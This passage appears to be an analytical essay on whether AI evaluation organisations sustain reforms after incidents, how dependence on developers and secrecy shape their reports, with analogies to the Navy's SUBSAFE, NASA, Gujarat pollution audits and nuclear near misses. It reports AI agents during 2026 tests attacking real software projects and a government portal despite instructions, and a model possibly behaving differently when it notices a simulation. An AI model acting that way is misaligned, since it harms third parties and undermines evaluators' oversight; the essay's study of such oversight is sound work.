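This is evidence against the idea that reform after a failure is usually for show, because the improvement was in whether rockets worked, which an organisation cannot fake. Madsen and Desai also found that knowledge from failure depreciates, though more slowly than knowledge from success, so their study is compatible with the one on drug companies. The launch industry may be unusually good at learning, since each launch tests the last repair in public.

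The shuttle program suggests that lessons also last longer when they are built into equipment. NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and the joint did not cause another loss in the 110 missions that followed. NASA lost the lessons that depended on people continuing to ask awkward questions and on someone paying them to do so. For an AI evaluator, a network that blocks outside connections by default should outlast an instruction to be careful with internet access. However, software is easier to change than a rocket booster, and an engineer can open a blocked connection in a few minutes.

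AI evaluators' attention has so far had little chance to fade, because incidents kept coming to light in 2026. AISI, Irregular and several developers disclosed incidents in July and August. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

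### How the US Navy kept a reform going

USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The US Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a safety programme that still runs today and is a well-known example of a lasting reform.

SUBSAFE exists to keep the sea out of a submarine's hull and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. It does not cover the reactor, the weapons or ordinary workplace accidents, for which the Navy has other programmes.

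Shipyards must keep what the Navy calls "objective quality evidence" for work within this boundary, which means statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. An experienced engineer's confidence in a weld does not count. The Navy does not certify the submarine for unrestricted operations without this evidence. To keep the certification, a shipyard that later opens a certified system for repairs must document its work and show that the system still meets the requirements.

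SUBSAFE also divides authority. A programme manager is responsible for the submarine's cost and schedule but cannot waive a safety requirement alone. A separate technical authority decides which options are acceptable, and the manager can choose only from those. A separate safety office checks compliance. Auditors examine each submarine before certification and regularly inspect the organisations that build and maintain the fleet. Staff receive yearly training that covers the loss of Thresher.

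Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan gave the results in October 2003 to a congressional committee that was considering what NASA could learn from the Navy. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which it had not certified under SUBSAFE.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years to 2026, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the drop in losses. But submarine design also improved greatly over that time, and nobody can say how much of the drop is due to SUBSAFE. The loss of Scorpion is also weak evidence for the programme, because investigators never established why it sank.

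Practice slipped even in SUBSAFE. In 1984, about 20 years after Thresher, the Navy ordered a review of whether people were still following the programme's discipline. The following year it set up an independent office for submarine safety and quality assurance. Audits then found discrepancies, and component failures raised further doubts about the quality of the work. This looks much like the fading that the pessimistic argument predicts. Unlike at NASA, however, people with authority over the work looked for the slippage, found it and strengthened the programme before another submarine sank.

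Their checks also missed a metallurgist's fraud at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington. From 1985 to 2017, she falsified results for more than 240 batches of steel, much of it for submarine hulls. She pleaded guilty in 2021. The rule required evidence that somebody else could verify, but for three decades nobody checked it thoroughly enough to discover the fraud.

SUBSAFE most plausibly kept working because of its division of authority, its power to withhold certification and its repeated audits. The Columbia board came to a similar view when it compared NASA with the Navy, and recommended that NASA create a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme. SUBSAFE's auditors work for the Navy, so a checker can belong to the organisation it checks, but it needs to be outside the chain of command responsible for delivering the submarine on time.

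An AI evaluator could copy this arrangement more easily than SUBSAFE's technical requirements. Engineers can measure the strength of steel, and the sea stays much the same from year to year. AI models become more capable, so a containment test that one model passes is much weaker evidence about its successor. The Navy is also the customer and can refuse to accept a submarine, whereas an evaluator that delays a test may lose its chance to see the model before release.

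### Who checks an evaluator's repairs

METR has argued that outside researchers should lead investigations of serious AI incidents or review them in depth, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The proposal is about incidents at AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to evaluators, because an organisation that overlooked a hazard may also overlook a fault in its own fix.

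The US agencies' guidance is less strict than SUBSAFE. It includes verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work after an incident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it also includes using independent external auditors and restarting only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. Under SUBSAFE, it would not be enough for the leader who needs the submarine to be satisfied. An evaluator could apply the guidance more strictly by giving the external auditor a veto over the restart, but nothing requires it to.

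Clients cannot easily check an evaluator themselves. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, points out that contracts usually cover the particular test and not the infrastructure beneath it. If an evaluator discovers months later that it set up its system wrongly, a client may have no way to find out whether its own test used the faulty setup. The commentary proposes that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", modelled on the records software companies keep of which version ran, how they configured it and who approved it.

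Such a record would be closer to the Navy's objective quality evidence than an evaluator's announcement that it has fixed the problem. Someone would still need to inspect the record, as the foundry case shows.

### What evaluators promised in 2026

AISI, Irregular and METR made public promises after their incidents in 2026. In the table below, "shown" means outsiders can see the promised work or its result. "Claimed" means the organisation says it has taken the step. "Not found" means no public record was found by December 2026, though the organisation may still have acted. The table also includes Anthropic, a developer, because it stopped outside tests and searched its own past tests.

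| Organisation | Promise or step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tighter network controls | Claimed | AISI's update of 1 October |
| AISI | Live monitoring of tests | Claimed | AISI's update of 1 October |
| AISI | Redesigned evaluations | Claimed, partly supported | The same update, and a later test in a simulation |
| AISI | Analysis of the agents' behaviour | Shown | Publication on 23 October |
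| AISI | Audit of past evaluations | Not found | A promise in August |
| AISI | Independent review by METR | Not found | An intention in August, with the scope unsettled |
| Irregular | Repairs and new safeguards | Claimed | Irregular's own report |
| Irregular | White paper on good practice | Not found | A promise in the same report |
| METR | Detailed update on its own evaluations | Not found | A promise on 31 August |
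| Anthropic | Halt and restart of external cyber evaluations | Claimed | Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic | Search of past hacking tests | Shown | Published findings |

AISI has the fullest record of reforms after a failure. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three and completed the first phase of a longer programme of work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the effort, which makes the changes more credible. But if AISI later asked the centre to check them, the centre would be partly judging its own work.

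Test results that AISI published in September give some public evidence of the redesign. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inside a simulation, so the model's attacks on software projects touched no live systems. Even when the instructions said that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. The test shows that AISI can study this behaviour without endangering third parties, and that clearer instructions are not a sufficient safeguard. It does not show how AISI now runs its other hacking tests.

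AISI (2026) published its analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project on 23 October. AISI had promised this analysis, and it may help other evaluators understand the models, but explaining the model's behaviour cannot show whether AISI's new monitoring works.

An audit of past evaluations and an independent review are the only two of AISI's promises with no public result, and they are the two from which outsiders would learn most about its conduct. The audit could show that July was exceptional or that earlier tests had gone wrong unnoticed. In its August report, AISI said it intended to work with METR on the independent review and was still discussing its scope. METR's list of updates includes no such review up to its latest entry on 5 November, but the list omits some of METR's publications.

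In August, METR reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties, and said it would share a more detailed update "soon". No such update appears on the same list. The lack of findings is reassuring only if readers know how many tests the scan covered and what it could have detected, which are details the fuller update could provide.

Irregular promised a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company says it has fixed the faulty test and notified the affected parties. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates that statement to 14 August. Irregular also describes more manual review of what models do and a new internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It does not say whether that team can stop a test. If it can, the arrangement would resemble part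 of SUBSAFE's division of authority.

According to the report, Irregular's evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, and none of the listed changes would lengthen that. The new protocols are meant to prevent mistakes "while meeting the constraints of the testing process", so the additional checks will apparently have to fit into the same two or three days. NASA's experience suggests that a reform is likely to weaken first under this kind of time pressure.

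Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations after the summer's incidents and later restarted them. A halt is stronger evidence of seriousness than a new policy, because the developer loses time and information about its models. The restart is harder to interpret, because outsiders would need to know what condition the evaluators had to meet and who decided that they had met it.

Anthropic also gave a clearer account of its past tests than the evaluators did. According to Blaze Media, it searched 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs. Anthropic did the search itself, so readers have to trust its methods, but a later investigator can check the published numbers. AISI, Irregular and METR have not yet given a comparable total for their own past tests.

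The table could support the pessimistic argument, since the missing items include an independent review and two accounts of past or current testing. But they may be missing for innocent reasons. Outside reviews take longer than internal repairs because the parties must agree on access and confidentiality. Between 20 October and 5 November, METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and its study of OpenAI's monitoring, so its staff had plenty of other work.

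### Why it is too early to see decay

Four or five months is long enough to tell whether an organisation has delivered what it promised, but not whether a reform will decay. A reform has to be working before it can decay, and people take time to neglect it. The clearest sign of slippage in SUBSAFE came about two decades after the loss of Thresher, and NASA flew successfully for more than 14 years between its return to flight after Challenger and the loss of Columbia.

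A lack of new incidents at these evaluators would also be weak evidence that they had changed anything. Irregular says that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, the company would probably complete its next 5,000 simulations without an incident even if it had changed nothing.

People may push to relax the new controls for good reasons. Help Net Security reported that AISI sees the main limitation of its Astra results as the possibility that the model noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Researchers who want more realistic results will have a reason to ask for live internet access again. AISI has said that staff must now justify such access, so their first request for a new model will test the reform better than anything AISI published in 2026.

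## Dependence on the companies being evaluated

An evaluator that adopts stricter controls may need more time for each test or refuse to run part of it. The company being tested can then choose a less demanding evaluator for its next model. Evaluators' staff know that the company decides whether to invite them back, so it can put pressure on them without making a threat.

A company can influence an evaluator through payment, future access to its models, jobs, and shared funders and friends. The effect is likely to appear in small decisions about what to test, how to word a finding and when to stop. Someone who repeatedly picks the less awkward of two reasonable options can end up with a biased report that contains no false statement. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens at AI evaluators, and the best evidence that dependence changes what auditors report comes from factory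 audits.

### Payment

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $200,000 per model and releases three models a year. A harsh report could cost the evaluator $600,000 a year. Staff planning the next test may favour tasks the client has asked about over tasks that might embarrass it. In the report, they may write "we found no evidence that the model can do this" rather than "we had too little time to find out". If the fee is fixed, each extra day of testing also costs the evaluator money, so staff have a reason to stop as soon as they have enough for a report.

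Evaluators disagree about whether to accept such fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Donations can support only a limited number of evaluators, and companies already pay the accountants who audit their books. But accounting also provides a warning. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for the audit. Both firms collapsed after Enron's accounting fraud came to light.

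METR relies on donations instead of fees, but AI companies also give it free credits, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that withdrew its credits after a critical report could therefore make METR's unrelated research more expensive too.

### Future access

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an evaluator's reputation depends on seeing those models early. An accountant who loses a client can find another company with similar books, but an evaluator that loses Anthropic's goodwill has no other way to test an unreleased Claude model. NPR described the relationship between evaluators and AI companies as a "lopsided power dynamic".

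The imbalance dates from the start of the field. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as pilots without the formal arrangements and access commitments METR thought evaluators should have.

Staff who worry that a company won't invite them back may not ask to run a model without its safety filters, or to interview the engineers who built it. They may describe a serious weakness as "an area for further work". If they see something odd on the last day of testing, they may put it in a footnote instead of asking for another week.

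METR's dealings with Anthropic are evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that companies will deny access to evaluators who criticise them. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's objections was that the survey Anthropic cited revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. From August to October, Anthropic nevertheless gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, which METR called "unprecedented", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

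So a harsh public review did not end that relationship. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the process had begun "earlier in the year" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026), so the two may have agreed on it before the May review. METR is also the best-known evaluator in the field, so dropping it would attract attention. Small evaluators have less protection, and outsiders never hear about those that kept quiet or that no company invited.

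The report from those 11 weeks, published on 5 November, is harder to interpret. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. The findings were awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be pleased that its models were improving so fast. Because Anthropic might have welcomed the findings, they are weak evidence that METR is independent.

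### Jobs

AI companies pay well and recruit many of the same people as evaluation bodies do. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company may choose a test that shows off technical skill over a dull check of the company's procedures. They may also soften criticism in meetings with a possible future manager, or stop asking questions once that manager seems irritated.

Evaluation bodies also hire people from the companies they evaluate. A former employee may own shares in the company or accept an old colleague's explanation too readily. One who left in anger may judge the company too harshly.

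Evaluators would lose a lot of expertise if they refused to hire former employees of the companies they evaluate. Someone who helped build a company's monitoring system knows where it is likely to fail, and few people outside the companies have worked on a frontier model. The field therefore needs rules about which evaluations these hires may work on and what they must disclose.

### Shared funders and friends

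In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators and AI companies belong to the same small network. He mapped links between AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations. Many of the members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, the head of Guidelight, a safety standards organisation, previously advised OpenAI and worked for an effective altruist funder.

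By METR's own test, a conflict of interest exists if publishing the full details would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks readers to apply this test to a comparable case, in which a charity with ties to BP and Shell funds a group that inspects both companies, and few people would call that group independent.

The comparison with a charity that has oil money is weaker than it looks. Such a charity might want its inspectors to reassure the public, whereas many funders of AI safety believe that AI could kill everyone and may prefer evaluators who find danger. Beliefs that evaluators share with their funders could therefore make reports too alarming as easily as too lenient. These beliefs may have more effect on what evaluators test, for instance by favouring loss of control over fraud or discrimination. Bak-Coleman's map also shows connections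 but not their effects, and he does not identify a finding that an evaluator changed because of a donor.

But he is right that perception matters in itself. Governments and courts cannot repeat most evaluations, so an evaluator that the public reasonably distrusts is much less useful, even if its work is accurate.

Friendship with a company's staff may affect when an evaluator stops asking questions more than money does. If an engineer at the company explains a strange result over dinner, an evaluator who is a friend may accept the explanation without asking for the logs that a stranger would request.

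### What paid auditors did in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how dependence affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to commission yearly pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator.

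The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which they called back-checks.
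- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), while back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than who the auditors were.

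Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

The researchers assigned plants to the new system at random, so they could be confident that it caused these improvements. They could not fully separate the effects of its parts, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks all began together. The fixed fee was also high enough to cover a proper audit, so some auditors may have become more accurate partly because they could afford to do the work.

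Applying the Gujarat result to AI is risky because AI evaluators probably face less temptation to report outright falsehoods. Gujarat's auditors had little public reputation to lose, while METR and AISI publish under their own names and other researchers criticise their work. The plants also had a strong reason to want false readings because the regulator could close them, whereas no regulator closes an AI company over a bad evaluation.

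But an auditor in Gujarat had to report a reading that somebody else could check by measuring again. An AI evaluator makes many judgements that nobody can check so simply, such as how hard to work on elicitation or whether a failed task counts as nearly solved. Dependence could affect these judgements without producing anything as obvious as a false reading.

The experiment also shows why banning fees that depend on the findings isn't enough. A plant in Gujarat did not need to pay extra for a clean report, because it could hire a different auditor the next year. An AI evaluator on a fixed fee faces the same pressure if the developer decides whether to renew its contract.

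### What predicts how many violations auditors record

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), they found that auditors recorded fewer violations when:

- someone on the team had audited the factory before;
- the team had less experience or training;
- every member of the team was a man;
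- the factory paid for the audit itself.

These auditors were not assigned at random, so the study gives weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment. A revisited factory may have fixed some of its problems, for example, although the researchers used statistical controls to account for such differences. They also counted only recorded violations and could not observe the true number.

The finding about returning auditors is the most relevant to AI. The field has a few dozen organisations, and perhaps two or three can run a particular test, so the same people will inevitably examine the same company again. A returning researcher already knows the company's systems and spends less time learning them. That knowledge may be worth less in a factory audit, which follows a fairly standard list, than in a complex AI company. The study therefore supports adding a newcomer to each team more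 clearly than it supports removing everyone who has been before.

If an evaluator dismissed everyone with industry experience in order to look independent, the replacements might find fewer problems because they lack the same training.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

AEF-1 is the Forum's attempt to set minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to 4 December 2025 and notes that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency, to which METR staff contributed. Evaluators therefore helped write the rules that outsiders use to judge them. Accountants and doctors have done the same, but the evaluators' involvement gives outsiders a reason to read the rules closely.

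The company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly state any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. It completes a checklist that includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Evaluators also need enough time with the system.

Evaluators that adopt a standard such as AEF-1 cannot make developers follow it. The Forum counts SecureBio among the early adopters, but SecureBio received only four business days with OpenAI's Astra, when AEF-1 often calls for at least 20.

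After Bak-Coleman's November post, people involved in the Forum's work contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1, but he was not reassured. On 3 December he made five criticisms in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). The wording of the standard supports some of them better than others.

His strongest criticism is that the checklist question about employment contains the word "simultaneously", so it misses an evaluator who left the company last month, finished a consulting contract with it or has a job offer from it. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about the past few years; *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months. His examples of people the question would miss include a researcher who advised OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to GPT-4o's system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another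 left OpenAI for METR and is credited on a METR report that assessed OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman also points out that one member of the team for METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question. But it disclosed the talks in the disclosure section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, so it met AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts. The fault is in the checklist, and it is serious because someone who reads only the checklist would see "No" and not learn about the talks.

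METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, but disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest. Readers still can't tell whether the talks affected the report. METR could have avoided the problem by asking the person involved to step aside, but it would have lost their expertise.

Bak-Coleman is also right that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, because its rule against control covers only the company under evaluation. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI held. He compares this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

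His criticism about family, friends and colleagues is less clear-cut. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before testing its models. No specific question on the checklist would catch this, but the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts plainly should. Specific questions are better because people who think of themselves as honest often don't recognise their own conflicts, but a long enough list would require everyone in a small field to disclose many of their friendships.

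He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with a company's power over future access. The same is true of any disclosure rule, because every evaluator would have to make the same disclosure, that it would like to test the next model. Only a commitment by the company, or a law, could remove the pressure this power creates.

His last criticism is that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum's later work does not clearly fix this. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, opposes frontier AI companies owning evaluators, governing them or doing other significant business with them. It also asks evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest in general, but does not mention donors with shares in the companies. An evaluator could address this with little effort by asking its largest donors about their holdings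 and publishing the answers.

His examples show that a reader could not rely on the checklist to find a conflict, but none of them shows that a conflict changed a result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to its staff's. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluation in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. McCandlish said METR's 11-week assessment was separate from that commitment, but he thought it showed why embedded evaluators were a good idea.

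Closer access solves some of the problems with short visits. An evaluator who visits for five days sees the model that the company has prepared for them. One who stays for a year can compare what managers say with what engineers do months later, notice that a safeguard no longer works, and ask a junior employee why. They also do not have to relearn the company's software on every visit.

Over the same year, embedded evaluators can also make friends at the AI company. They eat with the staff, hear about their deadlines and learn why each shortcut seemed sensible. They may begin to see a missed check as the engineers do, as an annoying formality skipped in a difficult week. Short and colleagues' finding about returning auditors suggests that familiarity can lead people to record less, and those auditors spent far less time at a factory than an embedded evaluator would spend at an AI company.

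Embedding evaluators in AI companies resembles nuclear inspection in the US. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors stationed at power plants, and normally moves each one after no more than seven years. But the Commission employs and pays these inspectors, and a plant cannot choose or dismiss them. When an AI company picks its own embedded evaluators, they work just as closely with the company but lack this protection from its influence.

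The AI Evaluator Forum recognised much of this danger. In its letter, it asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. It also calls for evaluators to have funding they can count on even if their conclusions anger the company, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and direct access to the company's board. The letter does not address how long one person may stay embedded at a company.

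The first appointments show how hard the conditions are to meet. Accenture agreed in September to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but in December 2025 it had announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude. Unless that joint business has ended, Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition on other significant business.

In November, OpenAI announced the first phase of its own embedded assessments. One of the assessors is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. As Bak-Coleman points out, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. If it does still hold the stake, OpenAI has given unusual access to its work to a company part-owned by its main rival, which could benefit from a critical report. This conflict would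 push Goodfire towards harshness, but a wish to keep OpenAI as a client could offset it, and readers would struggle to guess which pressure was stronger.

An embedded evaluator could limit its familiarity with the company's staff by keeping part of its team outside the company. The people inside would collect evidence, and colleagues who had never met the staff would interpret it. This would cost more, and the company would have to let the evidence be shared with the outside team.

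### Government institutes depend on companies too

A government institute can operate without fees from developers, but it still needs their cooperation. AISI needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, and separate agreement to test it without the filters that block hacking requests.

The governments that evaluate AI companies also want economic benefits from them. AISI belongs to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 about using AI in public services and supporting economic growth. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose job is to promote American business. Staff at both institutes know what their political leaders want from these companies, and an official negotiating a new data centre may not welcome a damning report about the company that would use it. There is no public evidence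 that either department has softened a report for this reason.

The institutes recruit some staff from AI developers and lose others to them, because government salaries are lower. The prospect of a future job at a developer may therefore influence public evaluators more than private ones.

A legal right of access would remove some of this dependence, because an evaluator would not have to please a developer to see its next model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, draft EU rules would entitle the European Commission to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under the draft, the Commission could also inspect the systems that run the model and have any level of access that a developer gives its own employees.

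It would still need people who could use this access. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. METR is also a partner of AISI, so in the independent review of the July incident it would be judging a partner's mistakes. In such a small field, AISI might struggle to find a qualified reviewer with no connection to it.

### Comparing the remedies

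Each remedy deals with only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No company pays its own evaluator directly | Companies control access, and perhaps the pool |
| Random assignment | Companies cannot pick a lenient evaluator | The same few evaluators keep returning |
| Rotation | Staff have less time to become too friendly with a company | Replacements come from the same small field |
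| Waiting periods | Staff have less reason to impress a future employer | Friendships and shared funders |
| Public funding | Evaluators need neither fees nor donors | Political pressure, and access unless the law guarantees it |
| Back-checks | Evaluators risk exposure if they shade a result | Blind spots that both evaluators share |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. The fund would be more stable than philanthropy, which the article describes as unpredictable and too small. But if the companies also decided which evaluators the fund supported, an evaluator that had offended one of them might find it harder to work for any of them.

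Industry money is much less dangerous when the companies paying it have no say in who receives it, so someone else needs to choose the evaluators for the fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers another model. Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but a plant owner cannot reduce its bill by complaining about an inspector.

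Random assignment is harder to copy because there are so few evaluators. Suppose three organisations can run a particular biology test and a developer releases three models a year. A random draw would give the developer the same evaluator as last time in one case out of three, and each organisation would test one of its models a year on average, so they would all still know one another. But the developer could no longer choose the evaluator most likely to be lenient, and evaluators would have less to gain from being lenient.

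Financial auditing has long used rotation and waiting periods. Under a US law passed after Enron's collapse, the partner who leads a company's audit must step down from that role after five years. An audit firm also cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. Five years is far too long for AI, where a model may last only months, and a long ban on changing jobs could drive good people out of evaluation. A less restrictive rule would require evaluators to leave any evaluation of a company on the day they start discussing a job there.

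Public funding would free evaluators from relying on clients and donors, but it is no more secure than a client's contract, because a new minister can cut it. It works best when evaluators have a legal right of access to the companies they evaluate and their funding is guaranteed for several years.

AI evaluators could copy the back-checks more easily than any other part of the Gujarat experiment. A plant's pollution changes from day to day, but a developer can preserve the exact version of a model, so a second evaluator can repeat a test months later. The second evaluator would need the same access, and should choose some of its own methods so it doesn't repeat the first evaluator's mistakes.

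A second team would need to repeat only some of the tests. If it checked a random fifth of all evaluations and recognised every shaded result it checked, an evaluator that shaded ten reports would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being caught. Real back-checks would miss some cases, because evaluators can honestly disagree about how to run a test. If the second team recognised only half of the shaded results it checked, the chance would still be about 65%.

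These figures assume that the choice is random and that the developer cannot refuse. At present it can refuse, because the second evaluator would also need its permission. A developer could give that permission in the contract for the original test, before anyone knows the result.

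## What secrecy does to an evaluator

The contract for a test usually limits what the evaluator may say about it afterwards. Evaluators have to keep some secrets, because they handle unreleased models and dangerous information. But people can't learn from a mistake they never hear about. Evaluators also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with danger, and some information doesn't reach the people who need it even though nobody is trying to hide it.

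### Four kinds of secrecy

Secrecy is legitimate when publishing the information would hurt someone. Canada's industry department, ISED, belongs to the international network of government evaluators. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default but would withhold methods for getting round a model's safeguards and test material that could help someone build a weapon. It would also withhold a large share of ordinary test questions, because a model that has seen them in training will score well whatever its real ability. Trade secrets, such as how a developer trains its models, are legitimate secrets too.

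Contractual confidentiality covers whatever two parties have agreed to keep private, whether or not the information is dangerous. An evaluator may have promised not to name a client or even reveal that a test took place.

Reputational secrecy protects an organisation from embarrassment. People seldom admit to it, and it is easily confused with better reasons for secrecy. For example, Charnock and colleagues describe the security risks of giving outsiders deeper access to a model. The same sentence lists evaluators learning how to bypass the model's filters and "reputational damage if concerning model behaviours became public". Publishing a bypass would help criminals, but the public wants evaluators to find concerning behaviour.

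In her study of the Challenger disaster, Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" to describe how an organisation's division of labour, hierarchy and reporting rules unintentionally hide danger signs from people who need them. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold to fly, and their managers overruled them. NASA managers who had heard the argument did not tell the officials who made the final decision. In Vaughan's account, the NASA managers were following the rules as they understood them, which did not require them to report a dispute that had been settled at their level.

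These kinds of secrecy obstruct learning in different places:

| Kind of secrecy | Within a team | Between teams | Between evaluators | With the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Colleagues without clearance cannot check the work | A lesson from one developer's model stays behind a barrier | Others cannot see enough detail to avoid the same mistake | Readers cannot inspect the test |
| Contractual | Staff are unsure what they may discuss | Teams with rival clients cannot compare notes | Nobody can warn others without a client's permission | Readers do not know who was affected |
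| Reputational | Junior staff hide errors | Managers call a failure a one-off | Each evaluator thinks its own failure is unusual | Reports leave out totals and causes |
| Structural | A real warning looks like the usual false alarms | Each team assumes the other has checked | Nobody knows whom to tell | The important fact is in an appendix |

Secrecy can get in the way of learning even when there is a good reason for it. METR's data rules, for example, put "internal incidents" (presumably incidents at the AI companies it works with) in its most sensitive class of information, along with model architectures and release dates, and keep that class behind internal barriers. The companies would share much less without these barriers. But a METR researcher preparing a test for one company may never hear that a similar test went wrong at another the month before.

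A few people at METR are unusually well placed to notice such patterns. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR framed its main conclusion as one about AI companies in general, which is one way to share a lesson without exposing any one company's secrets.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

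The political scientist Scott Sagan studied organisations that had good reasons for secrecy. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used declassified documents and interviews to reconstruct near misses involving US nuclear weapons.

On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. The false alarm ended when nothing exploded at the predicted time. In November 1979, simulated data again appeared as a real Soviet attack, on the screens of NORAD, the command responsible for warning of such attacks.

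Sagan argued that organisational interests limited what the military learned from events like these. Admitting a near miss could damage a commander's career or lose a unit its mission, so people had reason to leave problems unreported, blame individual operators, or write histories in which the safeguards had worked. Classification was meant to keep information from the Soviet Union, but it also protected commanders from criticism by keeping these accounts from outsiders who might have challenged them. Often it also kept the accounts from other parts of the military that ran the same risk.

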